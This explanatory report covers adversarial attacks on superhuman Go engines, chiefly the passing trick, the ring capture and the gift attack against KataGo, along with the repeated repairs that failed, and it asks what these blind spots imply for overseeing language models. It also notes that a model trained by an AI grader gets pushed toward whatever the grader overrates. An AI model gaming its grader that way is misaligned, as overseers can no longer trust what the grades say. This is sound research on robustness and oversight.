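# Whether game-engine blind spots predict hidden failures in other superhuman AI

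## The question and the terms it needs

Go is a two-player board game that is thousands of years old. Computers played it badly for a long time, but in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. According to Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*, AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and from millions of games against itself.

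Its successors are stronger still. The best one that anyone can download is KataGo, which the computer scientist David Wu released in 2019 and which many professionals use to analyse their games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, with a head start of two stones (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026). He won the match 2–1. In the deciding game, the head start was worth eighteen and a half points and gave him a 99% chance of winning at the outset, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

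Yet in 2022 and 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat KataGo with no head start. Pelrine is much weaker than Shin. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. On the public server KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, a customised KataGo. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones. According to *Human games*, the research team's page of game records, a top human player with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

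Pelrine, who was no better at Go than the professionals, had studied the games of another program, which he and his colleagues had trained solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the trick. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones until KataGo's own stones form a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from February 2023, calls the games shocking because KataGo loses from positions that a weak human player could easily win.

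People disagree about what these blind spots imply for other AI. Much work is now given to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply, and their supervisors often cannot check the answers themselves. If a program can beat every professional and still miss what a club player sees, then a long record of good answers may be a poor guide to whether a language model has hidden failures. But Go engines may be unusual, because they have a narrow domain and small networks, train on games against themselves, and search before every move. In that case, the lesson may apply only to them.

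### How a game engine works

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last of them captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it can't be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two opposing groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. Beginners therefore learn early to count liberties. No move may recreate an earlier board position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever holds more of the board wins, after White gets a few points for having moved second.

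In chess, each side moves six kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares and wins by checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that the opponent cannot stop. A pawn that reaches the far edge of the board turns into a stronger piece. Many games end in a draw, for example when too few pieces remain for either side to force checkmate. Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has one correct result under perfect play, even if nobody knows what it is.

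An engine, meaning a program that plays such a game, is usually built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a board position and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates who is winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network, with no look-ahead, plays about as well as one of the top hundred players in Europe.

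The engine uses the network within a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network there and uses the resulting value to update an average for each move along the way. It then returns to the current position and repeats the process, following the moves that look best according to the policy and the averages so far. Each pass is one visit, and after a set number of visits the engine normally plays the move that received the most. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits per move for a KataGo network from the end of 2023. Pelrine has beaten KataGo when it was using 100,000 visits per move.

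The search would find perfect play with unlimited visits, but with any realistic number its result depends on the network's values at the positions where it stops. If those values are wrong for a whole class of positions, the search mostly averages wrong numbers. It corrects them only when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

The network gets its skill from self-play. It starts with random numbers, and the engine plays copies of itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search favoured and the value towards the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves. For KataGo's strongest network of 2022, this process took the equivalent of more than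 15,000 days of computing on one high-end graphics chip. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same design. Stockfish, another chess engine, pairs a much smaller network with a different kind of search that examines far more positions.

### Average case and worst case

Let *s(x)* be a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system does in situation *x*. Average-case performance is the mean of *s(x)* over the situations the system usually encounters. Worst-case performance is the lowest value of *s(x)* across all situations.

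A system's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Suppose a system always fails in one class of situations, which makes up one situation in a thousand, and never fails elsewhere. Its average is 0.999 and its worst case is 0. KataGo seems to be close to this case. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu guessed that large rings of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If that is right, an engine could misplay all of them with little effect on its results against ordinary opponents.

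An adversary is a program or person that looks for inputs on which one particular system fails. It steers the game towards the ring, so the one case in a thousand comes up in nearly every game. It doesn't need to be good at Go to do this. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, comfortably beat the adversary program that beats KataGo.

In game theory, exploitability measures a fixed strategy's worst case, which is how much the best possible opponent can win against it beyond the game's fair value. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, but any adversary that wins reliably gives a lower bound on it.

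All this makes "superhuman" ambiguous. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in July 2024, Wu described strong Go engines as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, had begun calling them "typically superhuman". This report follows Wu's distinction and calls a system superhuman if it is better than the best humans on average over ordinary cases, however it performs in the worst case.

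### Blind spots and uneven profiles

A system has an uneven profile if it is strong in some fields and weak in others. A Go engine, for example, cannot play chess, and nobody finds that alarming. If a language model wrote better code than any programmer but could not judge distances in a photograph, that would be awkward but manageable, because users could test it field by field and use it where it is strong.

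A blind spot is a class of situations, within the domain where a system is superhuman, that the system reliably gets wrong and a competent human gets right. An occasional slip does not count, because it does not recur on demand. A position so deep that every human would also misplay it does not count either. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has some weak spots, since no computer can play Go perfectly; the surprise was that a person could see the one they found. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard to define robustness, calling an engine "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.

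A blind spot differs in practice from an uneven profile because people who rely on a system can plan around a weakness only if they know its limits. A blind spot lies where the system's record is best, so they are least likely to look for it there. The distinction arguably depends on how finely the domain is divided. KataGo would merely have an uneven profile if "Go with large rings" counted as a separate field, but nobody divided Go that way before 2022.

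The definition also requires a human who gets the answer right. Such a person is easy to find in Go, and the rules settle any dispute. When a model does work that its supervisors can't judge, the model might fail just as systematically without anyone being able to notice.

### Four claims inside one prediction

"Other superhuman AI will have blind spots too" sounds like one prediction. It bundles at least four, and each can be true or false separately:

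1. Blind spots exist in other systems that outperform people.
2. A cheap search finds them, where "cheap" means cheap next to the cost of building the system.
3. They survive repair: after developers train the system on the failures, new failures of a similar kind remain.
4. They matter for supervision, meaning that they undermine people or programs whose job is to check an AI system's work.

A flaw can exist without being easy to find, as happened in Go. KataGo had been public for about three years, with enthusiasts and professionals playing it constantly, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring. Training their adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, an amount that is easy for a laboratory to supply but hard for a hobbyist. The team also nearly missed the flaw. Gleave has recalled that after they patched an earlier, more trivial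 weakness, they doubted the method would work again and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

A weakness that is easy to find may still be an ordinary bug that developers can fix permanently by training on it. In Go, such repairs have failed so far. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Repairs might still work in a language model, which learns from far more varied data.

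Even incurable blind spots would do little harm in a setting where nothing steers towards them and a rare failure is tolerable. The worry is greatest when one AI model supervises another by grading it during training. Training pushes the graded model towards whatever the grader overrates, so it acts as a search for the grader's blind spots even if nobody intends an attack. This search is long and well funded, so it could find weaknesses that would be expensive for outsiders to locate. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does in practice.

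### The two positions

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argue in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that worst-case robustness lags behind average-case capability. They reason that KataGo should be hard to exploit. It is far better than any human, and an attacker is limited to legal moves. Go is also zero-sum, so resisting an opponent is the whole task, and self-play should already have found and fixed any easy weakness. The engine also searches ahead before it moves. If a system with all these advantages still has a blind spot that an amateur can exploit, they argue, systems without them probably have blind spots too. They add that image classifiers and language models also fail under attack.

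FAR.AI's March 2023 research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, gives a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never do. The bar for a solution is low, since attackers must be unable to cause catastrophes but may still cause bounded losses. The figures are subjective, and FAR.AI concedes that Go results may not carry over to other settings and that more capable systems are often more robust. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable.

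The other position comes mostly from critics on the online forums where AI safety researchers discuss such results. One called the attack a curiosity at best, arguing that it exploits a weakness one specific type of network has with large loops on a board, and that new training will almost certainly remove it. Another asked whether the work showed anything more than that attacks succeed against programs built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo. These critics can accept every number in the Go papers, but they deny that the results reveal much about a language model, which has a different architecture, different training data and a much larger network.

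The quick-fix part of this view has not held up so far, since Tseng and colleagues could still beat a May 2024 version of KataGo with a variant of the ring, well over a year after KataGo's developers began training against the ring. That result doesn't test the part about other kinds of AI. A defender of the research pressed the first critic for testable predictions, and doubted that anyone would offer thousand-to-one odds against researchers finding new weaknesses in fifty working years of searching. The critic replied that the remark had concerned only this one weakness, which looked solvable.

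Gleave recalls that when he started the project, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. About half of them thought it extremely unlikely that he would find such a vulnerability in a Go engine, and the other half thought that such vulnerabilities obviously existed and were not worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. Gleave had thought it highly likely that weaknesses existed but had no idea how hard they would be to find, and he came away believing that robustness improves less with scale than he had assumed. He ran no survey beforehand, even an informal one, and has said he wishes he had, so the roughly even split rests on his memory.

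## What theory says about average and worst-case play

### Rare situations barely affect the average

Training lowers a network's average loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets across the training data. If one type of situation makes up a share *p* of those data, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − *p*) × (loss on everything else) + *p* × (loss on the rare type)

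If *p* is one in a thousand, an improvement on everything else counts 999 times as much as an equal improvement on the rare type.

The same is true of match results. If an engine loses every game of a type that occurs once in 1,000 games and wins all the others, fixing the flaw completely would raise its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Against an equal opponent, the flaw lowers its win rate by even less, about 0.05 points, because the engine would have lost half of those games anyway. The two would have to play about four million games to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

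Suppose an opponent can steer 97% of games into the rare type. That opponent wins at least 97% of the time, even though the engine has not changed. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman.

A system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often in a small class of cases. If it fails in a share *e* of all cases, it can fail in up to *e/p* of the cases in a class that makes up a share *p* of the total. For the average alone to guarantee a failure rate below 10% in a class that makes up one case in a million, it would have to be below one in ten million.

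One remedy is to minimise the loss on the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, set a minimum group size and minimise the loss on whichever group of at least that size is doing worst, without specifying the groups in advance. But a group far below the minimum size still gets little protection, and average performance can suffer. In a simulation in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), ordinary training had the lowest average loss of the methods compared but the highest loss on the minority group.

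A network can still learn to handle rare situations correctly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn separate skills in order of how often the data require them, so rare skills come last. How much later they come depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated two unrelated skills competing for the same network. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, the time needed to learn the rarer skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under Adam, a widely used rule that rescales each adjustment, learning time increased more slowly as the skill became rarer. When they trained a small real network with Adam, a skill ten times rarer took only about twice as long to learn.

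A network may also handle a rare case because it learned what it needs from common ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training teaches the prerequisites for a narrow skill. The argument from averages therefore shows that training can leave blind spots, but whether a given network has any depends on how well it generalises.

### What a single rating hides

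Chess and Go players usually express strength as an Elo rating. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the underlying model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. On the usual scale, a player rated *d* points higher wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 97% win rate therefore corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(97/3), or about 600 points.

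By that measure the adversary is 600 points stronger than KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, so they should be rated higher still, but KataGo easily beats amateurs who don't know the trick. No list of ratings can fit all three results. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) notes that an Elo rating is valid only for the pool of players under consideration. KataGo's rating is accurate for the pool it comes from, where almost nobody aims for the ring.

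### Exploitability

A measure of the worst case has to leave the pool out. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and let the two players take each side equally often, so that the game's fair value is 0. Write *u(σ, τ)* for the average result of strategy *σ* against strategy *τ*. Because the game is zero-sum, *τ* gets −*u(σ, τ)*. The best response to *σ* is the strategy that makes *u(σ, τ)* as low as possible, and exploitability is what that opponent wins:

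exploitability of *σ* = − min over all *τ* of *u(σ, τ)*

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and a player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each strategy in such a pair is unexploitable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines exploitability for games with unequal sides. The definition takes the game's value for each side under perfect play, subtracts what the strategy earns against the opponent's best response, and averages the two differences.

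Finding the exact best response requires working through the whole game, which is infeasible in Go. But once one player's strategy is fixed, that player becomes part of the environment, and the other faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues train a network on this problem and combine it with a tree search that uses the fixed player's own policy to predict replies. The true best response does at least as well as any trained opponent, so the trained opponent's average score is a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent that wins 97% of games and loses the rest shows that exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94.

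Researchers can check the method in games small enough to solve exactly. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a near-perfect strategy won about 30% of the maximum possible winnings against a weak trained player, while the learned best response won 93%. Playing soundly is different from looking for an opponent's weaknesses, so an engine can have an excellent record against strong opponents and still be highly exploitable.

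The bound works in one direction only, because a failed attack may mean either that the engine is sound or that the search was poor. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess engine they had trained themselves. They beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat versions saved at 100,000 steps or later. They suspect that their attacker, which started with random weights, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

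Exploitability is also of limited use for comparing programs in Go and chess. A strong chess program that loses to one sequence of moves has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Since no engine plays Go perfectly, most engines probably have an exploitability close to the maximum. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training it takes. On that view, the 0.94 is less surprising than how little training the attack on KataGo took.

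### Why self-play can miss a weakness

Self-play trains a program to beat its own latest version. This works if strength is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the learner makes no lasting progress. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained programs is the sum of a transitive part, which self-play is suited to, and a cyclic part.

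*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, two programs identify themselves to each other through their stones on one half of the board, and a prearranged table then determines which one deliberately loses. Such programs play terribly. The paper also proposes that cycles are plentiful at middling levels of skill and die out towards the highest levels, as a spinning top narrows to a point. That would favour self-play, because a very strong program would be above the levels where cycles occur.

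Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo fits this picture badly. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat its adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In the formal version of the spinning top, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can therefore exist only within a single layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with amateurs. Either real engines do not fall into such layers, or KataGo is much further from the top than its results suggest.

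Go has no hidden information, so some fixed way of playing it is perfect, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable player can be beaten. A program that stored an exact value for every Go position and kept revisiting all of them would eventually find perfect play. The obstacle is that real engines approximate these values with a network and train mostly on positions from their own games. If neither copy of an engine builds a ring of stones during self-play, neither learns to punish one, and positions with rings remain rare in training.

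Several methods aim directly at an unexploitable strategy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, summarise the main families:

- Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all earlier strategies.
- Population training, in the form known as double oracle, keeps every earlier strategy, works out the equilibrium mixture among them, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the collection. An old trick stays in the collection, so it continues to count.
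- Counterfactual regret minimization tracks, for every situation a player can tell apart, how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts play towards the actions it regrets not taking. The average of its strategies over time approaches a Nash equilibrium.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, instead penalises departures from a reference strategy, which makes learning converge where it would otherwise cycle. The strategy it converges on becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) chose this method because minimising exploitability directly would have required estimating best responses throughout training, which is infeasible in a game that size. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against human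 players.

All these guarantees hold for exact calculations repeated without limit, which a network only approximates. Rudolph and colleagues compared network versions of the methods over 7,000 training runs, on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. The methods built on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization did no better than well-tuned self-play. Four of the five games were fairly similar, and the team tested only one version of each method, so the result is far from conclusive, but it suggests that a convergence proof is a poor guide to which trained program will be harder to exploit.

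Tuning matters because the successful self-play methods reward a program for staying somewhat unpredictable. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a later Stratego program trained with such a reward. Withdrawing the reward too quickly brought fast early gains but often left the program easy to exploit. The final version beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, which made this a better test than an ordinary match. Still, twenty games against one person is a far smaller search than the years of public play that did not expose KataGo's ring weakness.

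### What search guarantees

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) found a gap in the standard 2006 proof that unlimited search finds the best play, and supplied a sound proof for problems with a single decision-maker. The new proof requires a suitable bonus for trying neglected moves. The guarantee for a finite search is weaker. If the network's values at the positions where the search stops are wrong by up to *ε*, the result after *n* simulations can be wrong by up to *δε* plus a term that shrinks like 1/√*n*, where *δ* is below 1 and depends on the depth of the search. More simulations at the same depth shrink the second term toward zero but don't reduce the first.

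*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows how long the search can take to find the best line in an example designed to be hard for it. A player faces a chain of 20 decisions and can stop or continue at each. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, each later stop gives 0.05 less, and continuing to the end gives 1. Every step along the best line looks worse than stopping, so the search keeps returning to earlier stops. If the network gives both moves equal probability, the paper's formula for AlphaZero-style search requires at least 2^256 visits, a number with 78 digits, to reach the end once. (The paper prints 2^2048, apparently because it uses natural logarithms where the formula calls for base 2.) Checking every line of the tree would take about a million steps.

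Positions like this may be rare. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such worst-case results do not explain why tree search works so well in Go with a modest number of visits. But the ring resembles the chain in that KataGo's prospects look excellent along the losing line until shortly before the capture. An engine can beat every human with far fewer visits than it would need for the guarantee to help.

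### What carries over to systems that play no game

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It has no opponent, so it cannot cycle through strategies as a rock-paper-scissors learner does, and there is no equilibrium it could fail to reach. The weaknesses of self-play therefore give no reason to expect blind spots in such a model, and better self-play would not remove any it has.

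The argument from average loss does carry over to language models, because pretraining also minimises an average. A model that answers 99.9% of test questions correctly could fail every question of a type that makes up less than a thousandth of the test, or it could make scattered errors that nobody could reproduce. The average and the bound are the same in both cases, so theory alone does not distinguish them. It also does not establish how many such types there are, how easily someone could steer a model towards them, or how much harm the failures would do.

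## Attacks on Go engines and the attempts to repair them

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against KataGo to test whether the engine had blind spots and how much work it would take to find them.

### How to train an adversary

The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can also run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights, a level of access available to anyone who can run a copy of the program. KataGo is not updated during the attack, so it does not learn from its losses.

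The adversary trains much as it would in self-play, except that it plays against KataGo and learns only from its own moves. As in the attacks by Timbers and colleagues, its search uses the opponent's own policy to predict the opponent's replies.

The adversary's network starts with random parameters and would lose every game against the full engine, so it trains against opponents that get stronger in steps. KataGo's developers have published its old versions, and the adversary begins against an early, weak one. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version. After the last version, KataGo's search budget grows from 1 visit per move to 131,072. The adversary's network stays small. Tseng and colleagues count about 1 million parameters in a network of its size, against 47 million in the KataGo network it attacks.

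The adversary remained a weak player, so its high win rate did not mean it had become the better one. In a month on KGS, it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Computer programs usually play Go under rules that require no judgement at the end. After two passes in a row, the program counts the board exactly as it stands, and an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary took one small corner and scattered some hopeless stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo had time to capture those stones, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count.

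Some observers suspected that KataGo was just playing in a human style, because two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo also misjudged its position. In 247 of 250 games it passed and lost, and after its last move it predicted, on average, a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

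This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a high-end graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. It also failed when a hand-written rule forbade KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside territory it could no longer lose. With that rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

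Even this simple patch had a side effect. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a contested corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to play in the corner and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, though it lost to the unpatched engine.

KataGo already contained several other such patches. Engines of its type are bad at ladders, long zigzag chases that are among the first tactics a beginner learns, so KataGo has a separate hand-written routine that solves them and passes the answer to the network. It also misplayed a notoriously complicated opening called the Flying Dagger until Wu added many variations of it to the training games. These patches work, but developers can only write them for flaws they know about.

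### The ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, and this time the adversary learned to capture rings. In one typical game, the adversary opens so badly that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary starts a small group that is dead by normal standards. It plays most of its other stones near the edges, leaving KataGo to dominate the centre. From move 74, it uses the dead-looking group to begin an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves, KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary's other stones surround the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. It plays elsewhere and loses the ring and the game. Wu suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once.

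The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the adversary still won 36 of 50 games at ten million visits. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues later revised this from 14% to 10% of the compute used to train KataGo, because they estimated that KataGo's training had taken more compute than previously thought. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, already won 94% of its games.

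The adversary learned a different attack before it learned to build rings. About two-fifths of the way through its training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search, in games where KataGo built a large group and ran it out of liberties. That method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a team that stopped training there would have reported that a moderate amount of search makes the engine safe. The adversary learned only towards the end of training to build rings whose danger lay too far ahead for the search to detect.

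Wang and colleagues also tried several simple scripts, such as playing random moves, playing around the edge or mirroring the opponent, but none worked well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits per move. KataGo's flaw was therefore not a general inability to handle strange play.

### Other engines and an unaided human

The ring sometimes beats engines other than KataGo, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network's weights. Wang and colleagues let the same adversary play two other superhuman engines without any further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (4%). These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these engines, and a novice should never win. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies and the other engines kept playing different moves.

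Pelrine used the same method without computer help during play and did much better than the program. While setting up the ring, he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He beat KataGo, and he also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. The program's win rates of 6% and 4% therefore understate how widely engines share the weakness. Its moves were learned to suit KataGo, and a person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent.

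This matters beyond Go because the developers of a closed system often count on attackers having little access to it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could learn an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one. Pelrine needed neither the network's weights nor its outputs, and he had not played thousands of practice games.

### Training on known bad positions

KataGo's developers quickly began training it to resist the attack. Wu spent hours selecting positions from the adversary's games and adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move.

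Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them along the middle of a side instead of in a corner. But its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had partly replaced one specialised skill with another.

Tseng and colleagues attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much training on such positions. After further training, the ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. A second adversary, trained from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, found a new attack.

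In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to take one stone back but can't, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up the position so that the forbidden recapture brings one of its dead groups back to life. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal, and KataGo's network receives a direct signal about which moves the repetition rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a level of search well above the superhuman threshold, but it became much less effective above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo without search. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research for general readers, calls it a blind spot two or three moves deep, which search can fix more easily than the ring.

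In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the May network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a larger, oblong ring. The training took 293 GPU-days on top of an existing adversary, less than 1% of the computing used to train the network. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

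So the May 2024 network would have scored almost perfectly on a test against known attacks, even though a new attack could be found with less than 300 GPU-days of compute. The same problem could arise wherever developers collect a system's failures, train on them and then measure progress on that collection. A language model that no longer fails on last year's attacks may have learned to handle the general problem, or only those attacks. Developers can find out which by paying someone to look for new attacks.

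### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers arguably made only a limited attempt at repair. Fewer than one game in a hundred involved the bad positions, because the developers wanted to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more intensive repair. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

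In every round KataGo soon learned to beat the current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it stayed resistant to all the earlier ones. Yet its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent was playing terrible Go. After every round the adversary found another way to exploit a ring, at least when KataGo searched little. Sometimes the group inside the ring was large, sometimes it was tiny, and sometimes the adversary let KataGo invade its territory rather than invading KataGo's. To a human these are minor variations, and someone who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo learned them more or less one at a time. The commenter under *Beyond the Board* suspects that KataGo has many separate flaws in how it handles rings, and that each adversary finds one or two of them.

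The ninth adversary beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. But this adversary had trained against every version of KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had not played any of the intermediate versions. One of them leaves many of its own stones in atari, where they could be captured on the next move. KataGo does not capture them. Meanwhile, the adversary threatens to cut KataGo's ring, and KataGo plays the one connecting move that lets the adversary capture the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other begins by passing several times and then builds another kind of ring. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

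The repair therefore did some good. Neither outsider could reliably beat the final version when it searched more deeply, whereas the original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo at the same setting almost every time. But it is hard to know how much of this protection is real. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, which could suggest that those versions were robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three, so the results would have looked much more encouraging if the experiment had ended after round eight. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries did poorly because they had got stuck on a mediocre method.

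### A different kind of network

The third repair used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in which every patch of the board can exchange information with every other patch in a single step. As far as outsiders know, KataGo and the other vulnerable engines all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of the board has to travel through many layers. Recognising a ring seems to require a global view, which this design makes difficult.

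Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go engine with a vision transformer from scratch. They estimate that it matched the top humans at 32,768 visits per move and surpassed them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo's developer had patched by hand and that this engine's training had left out.

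The new engine also had the ring weakness. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine and found this the easiest of the human attacks. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the sole cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

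### What the attacks and repairs cost

The table shows the main results from Tseng and colleagues. "Share" is the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the target's training. "New training" excludes the earlier adversary's training.

| Target | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Target's visits | Share | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
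| KataGo 2022, no repair | Original ring | 97% | 4,096 | 10% | 2,223 |
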